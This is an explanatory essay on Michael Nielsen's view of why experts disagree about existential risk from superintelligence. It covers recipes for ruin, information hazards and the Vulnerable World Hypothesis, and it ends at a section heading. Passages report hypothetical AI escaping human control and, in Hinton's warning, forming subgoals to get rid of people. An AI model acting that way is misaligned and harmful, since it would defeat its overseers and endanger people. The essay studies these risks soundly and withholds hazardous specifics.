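# Michael Nielsen on why experts disagree about existential risk from AI

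## The disagreement Nielsen sets out to explain

Michael Nielsen is an Australian-American physicist and science writer who works on existential risk ("xrisk"), especially the possibility that artificial superintelligence, hypothetical AI far more capable than people, could end humanity. Some of the best-known researchers in AI think this could happen, while others with much the same training think the idea is ridiculous. Nielsen shares the first group's concern, and since 2023 he has also tried to work out why neither group persuades the other. He thinks strong arguments on this subject are unusually hard to make, so people fall back on what they already believed and on the views of the people they associate with.

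### From quantum computing to AI

Nielsen made his name in quantum computing. According to *Michael Nielsen*, a short biography from the Astera Institute, a research institute, he completed one of the first PhDs in quantum information science, co-wrote the standard text on quantum computing, and later gave up a tenured position to campaign for open science. On his website, *Michael Nielsen's notebook*, he calls himself a Research Fellow at Astera, but the institute's page lists him as Resident Emeritus.

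Nielsen worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, before he criticized the companies that build them. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls writing his first network as a teenager, then concentrating on AI from 2011 to 2015 and writing a free online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Chris Olah and Greg Brockman credit the book with helping them get into the field. Olah later co-founded Anthropic and Brockman co-founded OpenAI, two of the "frontier labs" that build the most advanced models. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then decided to stop working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. He says in a footnote that xrisk was only one of his reasons, and that he thought it was likely to be some way off. In 2018, while sharing a house with Alec Radford and John Schulman, he watched Radford invent GPT-2, an ancestor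 of the models behind ChatGPT. He found the work exciting, but could not shake a feeling that its long-run effects might be terrible.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) describes growing up in the 1980s expecting nuclear war and worrying about overpopulation, acid rain and the ozone hole. In his twenties he noticed that many of the direst predictions had not come true. He came to see a kind of hubris in pessimism, since people easily confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". For decades he hoped that unforeseen progress would also resolve the worry about superintelligence, but by 2023 he thought the problem was rapidly getting worse.

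### The puzzle

Nielsen compares the disagreement among AI experts with how physicists responded to time dilation, relativity's prediction that a moving clock ticks more slowly than a clock at rest. As a teenager he thought the prediction obviously wrong, and he accepted it only because it explained a great many facts he could not otherwise explain. Physicists settled the matter remarkably quickly, and he says only cranks still debate it. He asks readers to imagine that physicists had instead formed two tribes, one that believed in time dilation and one that did not, which is roughly how he sees AI experts on existential risk.

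The persistence of the disagreement bothers Nielsen as much as the disagreement itself. In his experience, people in the debate revise their views on small points but seldom on the main one, and when someone's basic intuition does shift, the cause seems to be friends rather than evidence. He first blamed this on poor work. Later he decided that the problem was very hard, and compared it to the long dispute over measurement in quantum mechanics, where extraordinarily capable people have trouble making progress.

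That later comparison is fairer. Physicists can measure time dilation, but nobody can measure an extinction that a machine not yet built might cause, so there was little reason to expect AI experts to agree as quickly as physicists did. It is still odd that people are so sure. If the facts don't settle the question, we would expect many well-informed people to say they don't know, but the most vocal people don't say that.

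Part of the disagreement could be about what words mean. Nielsen defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He attaches two conditions: "better" has to be reasonably well defined, which leaves poetry in a grey zone, and humans must not already be near the best possible performance, which rules out noughts and crosses. In *ASI existential risk*, the text of a talk, Nielsen (2025) adds to the definition a considerable capacity to act in the physical world. He assumes that someone has built such a system, and sets aside whether large language models can lead to one and whether it will take decades.

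Strictly speaking, existential risk is the risk of human extinction. Nielsen uses "xrisk" more loosely to include catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, because the analysis overlaps and because war and collapse after such a catastrophe might lead to extinction anyway. The looser definition is convenient, but it changes who counts as a sceptic. A critic who thinks a billion deaths possible but extinction next to impossible is a sceptic only under the strict definition.

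### Two camps, and where they stood in 2026

The six people Nielsen quotes in *ASI existential risk* disagree too much for any definition to reconcile them. The quotations come from articles and essays published between 2015 and 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, is among those who are worried. He warned of "the existential threat of them taking control" and thought it might be sensible to stop developing AI systems further. Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton holds the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 per cent. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

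Nielsen contrasts them with Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, who called discussion of xrisk "preposterous" and "complete B.S.". Andrew Ng, co-founder of the research group Google Brain, compared concern about xrisk to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said the concern had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult".

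By the autumn of 2026 the three Turing laureates had not changed their positions. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reported Hinton's warning that AI, even without a bad actor, may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. Hinton also spoke at a briefing for US senators that September, and in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Bengio's view in November is clear from the CBS News headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun has left Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

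Three famous men with public positions to defend are a poor sample of expert opinion. One of them, Hinton, had also changed his mind earlier. In the passage Nielsen quotes, he says he takes the risk seriously "as I now do".

LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October. 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, writes that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity. Nielsen sets aside the question of what today's AI can do, since he asks what happens once ASI exists. But LeCun also said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule. This directly challenges Nielsen, whose fear depends a good deal on speed, because institutions have time to respond if change is gradual.

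Altman is harder to assign to one side. 박 names him and Amodei among the executives whose worries about uncontrollable AI prompted talk of slowing development, but both men run companies that build AI.

### What Nielsen believes

Nearly all of this public argument is about control. Hinton fears that machines will take it, and LeCun has said that ASI "will be under our control". Nielsen remarks in a footnote that it is interesting to ponder who "our" refers to, and his own position starts from that question.

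Nielsen thinks the risk is real and large enough to take very seriously, but has no strong feelings about its size beyond that. In the 2023 notes he expected ASI within three decades, perhaps much sooner, unless disaster or a major effort at slowdown intervened. He refuses to give a "probability of doom", the single figure people in the field often use to sum up their fears. He argues that people's choices can make catastrophe almost inevitable or extremely unlikely, and that a single number obscures this. The term began to frustrate him when he heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions had no effect on the answer. He calls it a "conceptual hazard", an idea whose mere use leads to mistakes, and thinks its main use is as marketing. His objection works well against a number presented as a plain fact about the future. It has less force against a conditional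 estimate, such as the chance of catastrophe if the companies carry on as they are, and his own forecast for ASI is conditional.

Nielsen thinks the root danger is the power that ASI confers. Loss of control, in which an ASI escapes human direction and pursues its own ends, is one case of this danger. He reasons that if a malevolent ASI could use some capability to take over the world, a person with an obedient ASI could probably use the same capability, or something like it, to do terrible damage. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a note that now replaces the textbook, Nielsen (2026) imagines ASI speeding up technology a hundredfold while social defences develop no faster than before. It would be as if every technological problem of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to the ozone hole, had arrived in 1901, with another set just as hard in 1902 and another in 1903.

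This shift from control to power rests on the belief that nature allows cheap and devastating technologies that an ASI could find. If it doesn't, an obedient ASI is much less dangerous than Nielsen supposes, and loss of control becomes the main worry again.

It also explains why he objects to technical alignment, which is work on AI systems themselves to make them controllable and keep them within accepted limits. He argues that such work can make one system safer, but it can't stop other people from removing the guardrails or building a system without them, and the destructive knowledge can be discovered either way. The work also makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, which speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities.

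### Four texts

The *xrisk* index on Nielsen's website lists ten pieces from August 2023 to February 2026. His account of why experts disagree is in three of them and in the note of November 2026.

Nielsen planned to spend a few weeks deciding what he thought, but the resulting notes of September 2023 took him several months. He wrote them as an imaginary interview because an essay would have implied more confidence than he had. The notes already contain most of his explanation, including the "persuasion paradoxes", his three reasons why a strong case for or against xrisk is hard to make. He also reports that he looked for a sceptical work as deep as the best books on the worried side and didn't find one. He was still "genuinely torn" on alignment. Someone who fears ASI may see practical alignment work as the only route to safe systems, or may avoid it because it brings ASI closer, and Nielsen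 could not say which was right.

Nielsen's talk of 14 April 2025 was about the disagreement itself. He went through sceptical replies to a scenario in which a doomsday cultist asks an ASI for a pandemic virus, to show how such arguments go rather than to convert anyone. He added that people who find rogue machines implausible go on to dismiss xrisk altogether, while many of those who accept xrisk go into alignment work. In a postscript of 3 June, written after a friend asked him for the best critiques of the talk, he defended the claim that alignment is a subsidiary goal by comparing it to a swimmer's weak arms, which the swimmer should strengthen but will end up a worse swimmer by thinking of nothing else.

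Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague at Astera, had raised the good objection that if a single ASI ends up dominating the world, its alignment is exactly what matters. Nielsen replied that alignment is still a subsidiary goal and that the market will likely supply plenty of it. He thought alignment work had probably brought such an outcome closer in time but made it less likely overall, and he admitted the issue was "genuinely very complicated".

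*Which Future?*, a talk Nielsen gave at Astera in January 2026 and published on 17 February, is more constructive. He recasts the alignment problem as how a whole civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values, with technical alignment as one part. On the disagreement, he adds that people's intuitions about hidden dangers depend heavily on their prior expertise. His doubts about alignment had grown by then, and he calls powerful and stably aligned AI systems an oxymoron.

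On 27 November 2026 Nielsen took his AI textbook offline. *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years* (Winer, 2026) reports that he removed its code from the hosting site GitHub at almost the same time. The removals probably have little practical effect, since the licence lets anyone share the book for noncommercial purposes and other users had already made more than 7,000 copies of the code repository. Nielsen says only that he does not want to help train people for the frontier labs' work, "even in a very small way". When he wrote the book, he expected AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to be many decades away. In a footnote that Winer quotes, he says he now thinks he underestimated how much money would go into AI by a factor of perhaps 1,000, and that the extra money brought powerful AI forward by perhaps 15 to 20 years.

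The note is addressed mainly to people at the labs who agree with Nielsen about the danger and build the systems anyway. As he presents their reasoning, a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody means about 800 million expected deaths, so if the technology is coming regardless, a more careful developer who cuts the chance to 9 per cent saves 80 million lives in expectation. He grants this "a certain surface plausibility", but says that the argument depends on whether the developer really does lower the risk, and that the labs bear the burden of proof. He does not believe an independent jury would find in favour of more than a handful of the people now working on frontier AI, if any. As evidence he cites broken promises, including Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop a 2023 pledge to pause if it could not guarantee safety, and he says similar criticisms apply to OpenAI. Both sides of this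 disagreement take xrisk seriously, and explaining why believers and sceptics differ does not settle it.

That account has three steps. First, concrete arguments about how ASI might cause a catastrophe are hard to make and can be dangerous to publish, so the debate stays abstract. Second, with little evidence to settle the question, people rely on their priors, the beliefs they held before they heard the argument. The most important of these are their hunches about whether "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity, can be discovered. Third, where neither argument nor evidence corrects those hunches, group loyalty and self-interest can shape what people believe.

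## Why the case for catastrophe stays abstract

Nielsen names three persuasion paradoxes in the 2023 notes. Two are about detail: a full account of how ASI could end humanity would be dangerous to publish, and people may be unable to write one at all. The other is that a convincing enough warning may lead people to avert the danger it describes.

### When the best argument is a recipe

The most direct way to show that a catastrophe is possible is to describe how it could happen, so that other people can check each step. Nielsen gives the example of an antimatter bomb. It is easy to speculate that an ASI might find a cheap way for almost anyone to build one, and just as easy to dismiss the idea. Working instructions would be much more convincing, because a physicist could verify them, but then any reader could build the bomb. Even a researcher who showed only that antimatter is a little easier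 to make than physicists had thought would strengthen the warning but also bring the bomb a little closer.

Nielsen concludes that people should avoid making such arguments, or even working on them. He compares them to an employee whose boss asks them to argue for their own firing, and who has a very good reason to do it badly.

In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Nielsen adapted the term "conceptual hazard" from it. Most hazardous information can stay secret without weakening an argument. For example, people can believe that a bank has an alarm without seeing the alarm code. But the hazardous part of a recipe for ruin is also the best evidence that such a recipe exists.

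Leaving out concrete detail makes the case for catastrophe less persuasive. Nielsen has noticed that people's concern often grows as the risk becomes more concrete to them, even when they have seen nothing decisive. He also quotes an AI investor's complaint that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". He understands the frustration, but thinks the vagueness is something to "celebrate and preserve".

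### The opaque wall

Even if someone published a complete path to extinction, a sceptic could reply that it has nothing to do with superintelligence. Nielsen himself points out that any path people can describe in detail did not, by definition, need superhuman intelligence. Novelists similarly can't write convincing characters who are far cleverer than they are. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the general barrier in a 1993 essay as "an opaque wall across the future".

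"By definition" is a bit too strong. People may be able to describe a path that they could not follow in practice, because it would take a century of experiments or a million skilled workers. An ASI might get through it in a year. In the 2025 talk, Nielsen says that ASI could rapidly uncover technologies that would otherwise have taken centuries to find, so ASI may make a path much more dangerous even if people can describe it. The case for catastrophe has to stay abstract only for paths that people could not have thought of.

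It can also be reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. The same talk mentions Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised people watching its match against the champion Lee Sedol. People who know a strong program's record can sensibly bet on it to win without foreseeing any of its moves. ASI has no such record, so a prediction about what it could do rests on much less evidence.

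Nielsen adds that we can still say something about an ASI's limits. It won't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. It probably won't solve the halting problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether any computer program will stop. He also doubts that it will find fast ways to solve "NP-complete" problems, a large family of puzzles whose answers are easy to check but seem very hard to find.

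Sceptics can use limits like these to rule out a danger only if they know which danger to examine. In the 2026 talk, Nielsen recounts that physicists in 1946 investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. They could do the calculation because someone had specified the reaction. A sceptic who has to rule out every technology that an ASI might ever find has no specific process to analyse.

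The missing detail therefore makes it harder to argue either for or against the risk. In a footnote to the 2023 notes, Nielsen admits that he has mostly presented the paradoxes as obstacles to arguing for the risk, and explains how they also obstruct arguments against it. The lack of a detailed scenario is a reasonable objection to many warnings, including, he thinks, warnings about meteor strikes or natural pandemics. It is a weaker objection to warnings about ASI, because people who fear ASI have good reasons not to provide the scenario.

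### How much a missing scenario should count

Invented numbers make the footnote easier to assess. Imagine 1,000 warnings of catastrophe, of which 200 are about real dangers and 800 are false alarms. Someone who knows only this should give any one of them a 20 per cent chance of being real. Now suppose nobody can give a detailed scenario for one of these warnings.

Among 200 real dangers and 800 false alarms, the chance that a warning is real starts at 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of the real dangers and 90 per cent of the false alarms lack a detailed scenario, then 20 real dangers and 720 false alarms fit the description. The chance that this warning is real falls to 20 in 740, or about 3 per cent, and the sceptic's objection is very strong. If the figures are instead 90 per cent and 95 per cent, then 180 real dangers and 760 false alarms fit. The chance is then 180 in 940, or about 19 per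 cent, so the objection barely lowers it.

The same sums work for people who start from other beliefs:

| Belief before noticing the gap | If real dangers usually come with detail (10% v. 90% lack it) | If real dangers rarely come with detail (90% v. 95% lack it) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 3% | 19% |
| 80% | 31% | 79% |

The right-hand column is close to Nielsen's picture of the debate, in which people who start far apart notice the same gap in the argument and stay far apart, though none of them has made a mistake. Every figure is also slightly lower than its starting value, so the lack of a scenario doesn't support the believers' case. It would do so only if real dangers lacked detail more often than false alarms did.

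Which column is closer to the truth depends on why the detail is missing. Someone may have it and be keeping it secret, people may have chosen not to look for it, or the danger may be beyond anything people can work out. Secrecy can't be the main explanation, because Nielsen said in 2025 that "we don't yet know of any recipes for ruin". His case for the right-hand column therefore has to rest on the other two explanations, restraint and Vinge's wall. The wall matters more, because restraint can only explain why people lack details they would have found if they had looked.

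### What Nielsen publishes and what he leaves out

Nielsen has become more cautious about giving details. In the scenario from his 2025 talk, a doomsday cultist asks for a virus with several alarming properties, but Nielsen soon moves on to guardrails and institutions. He thinks the best objection to the scenario is that institutions would step in, for instance by controlling laboratory equipment and bringing in the police. He answers that ASI may develop too fast for them. People can debate the objection and his answer without knowing how to make a virus.

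The same talk includes a story about holding back detail. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a bomb was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published the remark in a 1974 book. Taylor hadn't revealed the method, but readers now knew there was an easy one to look for. According to Nielsen, Taylor's comments prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs for homemade nuclear weapons. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

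*Which Future?* was originally a talk that included a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics. Nielsen cut the section from the published text and left a note in its place. He writes that the material was all public and made the talk more concrete, but that he saw no good reason to collect it and present it in public. He chose to be vague, but he complains that anyone who discusses risks is "damned if you do, damned if you don't", since critics can dismiss a discussion as vague if it omits details or as irresponsible if it includes them.

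Nielsen had wanted the section partly to show how several moderately worrying discoveries can combine into something much worse. If they can, that is also a good reason to cut it, because a list of public facts may be more dangerous than any of the facts alone. He lost little by cutting it, because he kept the story of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American bomb test that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. That story also shows experts stumbling on a destructive possibility they had missed. It makes the general point without helping anyone repeat the accident, but we can't infer from it whether anything worse remains to be found.

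In the note of November 2026, Nielsen's explanation for the missing detail shifts from the problem of publishing a recipe for ruin to the lack of one. Sceptics understandably want someone to spell out the threats, he writes, but this is "intrinsically difficult" because people can't reliably anticipate future science and technology. People often speculate about biological threats, but he expects the worst threats to be technologies that nobody has imagined yet. This explanation is more candid and fits his earlier admission that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, but it gives sceptics less to examine.

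### Warnings that work without instructions

People should be suspicious of an argument that comes with an excuse for its lack of evidence. The seller of a perpetual motion machine can also say that the design is too valuable to show. Part of the answer is that explaining why evidence is missing doesn't supply it, so someone who started at 1 per cent in the numbers above has no reason to change their estimate. But if every request for detail met the same excuse, nobody could show that the claim was wrong.

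The excuse applies only to instructions, and a great deal of useful detail isn't instructions. A good example is mirror life, hypothetical bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Until recently, scientists were working on some of its basic elements out of curiosity. According to Nielsen, many of them then helped publish a warning in *Science* in 2024 and publicly gave up the work. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. That explanation gives a general mechanism, each part of which biologists can test against what they know, without giving a method for making the bacteria.

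Mirror life is a counterexample to the idea that only a recipe will persuade people, but it was an easier case than ASI. The people who had to be persuaded already understood the biology, so nobody had to publish anything to teach them. Heeding the warning also meant giving up only one line of research, which people may reasonably do on much weaker evidence than they would need to believe in human extinction. And people identified the danger without an ASI's help, so Vinge's wall did not apply.

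Stories about loss of control can be much more detailed. Nielsen cites one, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. Such a story can set out who builds which system, why they trust it, and when it escapes their control. Readers can argue with every step, and a reader with bad intentions learns little, because knowing how a company might lose control of an ASI does not give anyone an ASI.

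If such a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 35 per cent chance of coming true. Every extra step lowers that chance, but often makes the story feel more real. Nielsen himself warns that a plausible story is not the same as a well-tested model. But showing that one story is unlikely does not show that catastrophe is unlikely, since there may be many other routes to it. Believers can always offer another story, which sceptics understandably find exasperating.

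These stories also face this problem at the most important point, when the ASI is free to act and the author has to say what it does. If it uses a weapon that people already understand, the author again risks publishing a recipe, and if it does something beyond human understanding, the author can't describe it. Sceptics can still fairly ask for answers about the earlier steps, such as how fast ASI would speed up science, why defences would fall behind, and why governments would not react in time, because answering those questions doesn't require publishing a recipe.

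### Vouching for a secret

Somebody who found a terrible technology could convince other people that it exists without publishing it. They could show it to a few trusted reviewers, who would then report what they saw. For some kinds of knowledge, they could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a person knows something without revealing what it is.

A common illustration uses a colour-blind man and two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical. A woman wants to convince him that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, she would be right half the time and would get twenty right answers in a row only about once in a million attempts. He ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Cryptographers worked out how to do this with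 mathematics in the 1980s. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that they can turn any verifiable proof into a zero-knowledge proof.

Nielsen mentions zero-knowledge proofs in *Which Future?*, but for nuclear inspections rather than for arguments about risk. In March 2026 Google tried something closer to the second use. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that breaking the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies would take about a twentieth as many physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, as researchers had thought. They published a zero-knowledge proof that Google had circuits for the attack but withheld the circuits themselves, so that other people could prepare a defence without getting help with an attack.

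Trail of Bits, a security firm, explains in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) how it exploited bugs in Google's software to forge a proof of an even better attack, which it did not have. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Google's secret lasted two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, writes that he had found the improvement a year earlier and agreed to the proof as a compromise after meeting objections to publication. Then André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, used Google's earlier papers to work out circuits that need about the same resources to run, and published them.

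Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. He says that announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and that sometimes knowing a solution exists is enough to find it. The same thing had happened after Taylor's remark about the simple bomb. Gidney now thinks researchers should publish openly. That may be sensible for a quantum attack, since nobody yet has a computer that can run it and there is time to change the cryptography. It would be terrible advice for a recipe for ruin. His experience suggests that even the safest way of vouching for such a recipe would reveal some information about it.

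In a more serious case in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed a discovery that the US National Security Agency announced on 2 December. The two companies say the American announcement referred to their findings. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions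 about who had made it to the Americans.

Neither the companies nor Nielsen connects this episode with the persuasion paradoxes, but it suggests that people can believe in a danger they aren't allowed to inspect. The public has seen neither the attack nor a zero-knowledge proof, so it has to go by what two rival companies and two governments say and do. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and companies seldom go to that trouble over something they don't believe. The American agency has also urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up. An outsider still has to trust people with interests of their own, and can't tell how far the British centre checked the mathematics for itself.

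A recipe for ruin would be harder to vouch for than an attack on cryptography, which experts can test safely on their own systems. Nobody can safely test whether a technology would end humanity. A zero-knowledge proof needs a claim that someone can verify, and "this would kill everyone" is seldom one. Trusted reviewers could still give an opinion, much as the physicists did about the atmosphere in 1946. The companies were able to recommend a remedy for the cryptographic weaknesses, because newer cryptography without them already exists. A recipe for ruin may have no remedy, so people would gain less from a public warning.

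The biggest difference is that the companies already have their findings. They say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Before the tests, someone who predicted that AI would find such a flaw could not have described it, and a sceptic could fairly have called the warning vague. Afterwards, a few people knew the details and had good reason to hide them. Reviewers and zero-knowledge proofs can help only at that stage, because they can't confirm a danger that nobody has found. Nielsen now expects the worst dangers from ASI to be ones that nobody has imagined.

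## How beliefs about undiscovered dangers decide the verdict

Many people feel sure that a technology nobody has imagined yet could, or could not, end humanity, even though they have no way to examine it. In the 2023 notes, Nielsen uses a thought experiment to draw out these hunches. He asks readers to set AI aside and imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe that would let a bright teenager build a world-destroying device in a month, for $10,000, without arousing suspicion.

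The oracle questions are only about the laws of physics and what people can already build. Arguments about xrisk often start by giving an ASI godlike powers, and sceptics reasonably object that no machine would have them. With the oracle, both sides can put off that dispute. If a recipe for ruin is impossible, no ASI can find one, however clever it is. If one is possible, people can then ask whether an ASI would find it.

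Nielsen has put such questions to many people and is surprised by how much their answers vary. He asked on Twitter what would happen if someone fired a single electron at the Earth with an energy of 10⁶⁰ electronvolts, and even people with relevant expertise disagreed. Their disagreement is understandable, since current theories may not cover such an energy, but they at least knew exactly what they were disagreeing about. A question about every technology that physics allows is much harder.

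### Ice-9 and the argument from chance

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses nuclear weapons to test the common assumption that great destruction must take a lot of energy or money. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. That much electricity would cost roughly $50,000 at a wholesale price of about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, so energy is not why the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

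Ice-9, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, is an imaginary form of ice that stays solid at room temperature and makes any liquid water it touches freeze into more Ice-9. A crystal that fell into the sea would freeze the oceans and kill everyone and much other life, without needing a large source of energy.

A common reply is that if Ice-9 were possible, it would already exist, because water molecules have been colliding in the oceans for billions of years and some arrangement that could start the process would have formed by now. Nielsen finds this somewhat reassuring, because it means Ice-9 is unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years. But only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have formed by chance, and a designer who understands water well can search for the dangerous ones.

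Some rough figures show how tiny the fraction could be. Suppose a seed crystal needs 100 molecules, each in the right one of ten positions, which makes 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. The oceans hold about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each had produced a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years, fewer than one in every trillion trillion of the possible arrangements would have occurred. This calculation exaggerates a designer's advantage over chance, because real molecules tend to settle into stable patterns, so simple crystals have had far more opportunities to form than elaborate ones. The argument from chance is therefore strong against simple recipes with common ingredients and weak against complicated ones. Nielsen claims only that Ice-9's failure to form by chance doesn't rule it out, not that it is likely.

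Evolution is a more effective search process than the random drift of molecules, and Nielsen thinks it once found something a little like Ice-9. About 2.4 billion years ago, when the air held only traces of oxygen, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released it. The oxygen poisoned other forms of life and very likely caused a mass extinction. But it spread far more slowly than Ice-9 would, and some life survived, including our ancestors.

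Fire is a more familiar precedent, and in the postscript to his 2025 talk Nielsen calls it a sort of prototype recipe for ruin. Someone who had never seen fire would find it ludicrous that something could consume everything in its path, keep itself going, and destroy an area the size of a country. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, but by one estimate Nielsen cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fire. Defence can cost far more than attack, though in this case it also works fairly well, for about 2 per cent of national income.

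Nielsen thinks humanity was lucky with fire, which might have come close to a recipe for ruin if the air had contained much more oxygen. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fires would rarely start there, because carbon dioxide smothers most of them. But magnesium burns hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole planet alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, and the example doesn't show whether Earth has a similar hidden danger.

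### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

Bostrom named this general worry the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in a 2019 paper. He proposes that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a world like ours, where states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation if they could, even though they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

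Nielsen's version of the hypothesis is more extreme because it requires the technology to be cheap and easy to make. If the only fatal technology cost trillions of dollars and took a superpower to build, Bostrom's hypothesis could still be true, but Nielsen's would be false. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) also describes "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people had invented. One example would be an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, though he finds that implausible.

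Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He took this for granted for most of his life. He expected other people to lean one way or the other, but found a third group who don't want to discuss the question. He thinks they are in effect choosing the Friendly World Hypothesis without having to argue for it.

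Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in the usual way. The closest test would be to invent a cheap technology that wipes everyone out, and a long failure to find one wouldn't prove that none exists. People can reasonably decline to guess whether the hypothesis is true, but they still have to decide what to do about ASI in the meantime.

### From a hunch to a verdict

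In the 2023 notes, Nielsen says people have to hope that no recipe for ruin exists or, if one does, that ASI can't find it. If ASI finds it, they have to hope that safeguards keep people from learning it or, if people learn it, that nobody will be both willing and able to use it. Nielsen has strong doubts about all four hopes.

Disaster by this route requires all four hopes to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier hopes have failed. Nielsen assigns no such numbers, and the ones below are invented.

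| What has to happen | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for ruin exists | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| ASI finds it, if it exists | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| It gets past the safeguards, if ASI finds it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Somebody uses it, if people can get it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of catastrophe by this route** | **22%** | **0.6%** |

These two people agree about everything except whether a recipe exists, yet their estimates differ by a factor of forty. Arguments about safeguards or doomsday cults can't close that gap. Even if the sceptic became certain that ASI would find any recipe that exists, and that somebody would then obtain and use it, the sceptic's estimate would rise only to 2 per cent.

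The existence of a recipe has no special weight in the multiplication, though. Someone who puts the probability that one exists at 0.8 but gives ASI only a 0.02 chance of finding it also ends up at about 0.6 per cent. Beliefs about whether recipes exist decide the verdict only if people differ most on that point, and Nielsen's evidence that they do comes from his own conversations. He reports that people who worry about xrisk also instinctively expect somebody to discover a recipe one day. But the worry may cause the expectation, since a person who already fears ASI has a motive to find such recipes plausible.

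People can reasonably disagree about what ASI could find. Nielsen expects even an ASI to be far from all-knowing, and he describes three barriers. Some problems may be too hard for any mind. Others need expensive equipment, such as the particle accelerator used to find the Higgs boson. Still others need observations, because theory alone could not reveal that human bodies use DNA. He expects ASI to do best where accurate theories already exist, so a recipe based on well-understood physics should be easier to find than one that depends on unknown biology.

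The chance that somebody uses a recipe depends on how many people can. If a million people could follow it, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. With ten million people, it would be over 99.99 per cent. The 0.5 in the table is therefore low for a recipe that is cheap and easy.

### Where the hunches come from

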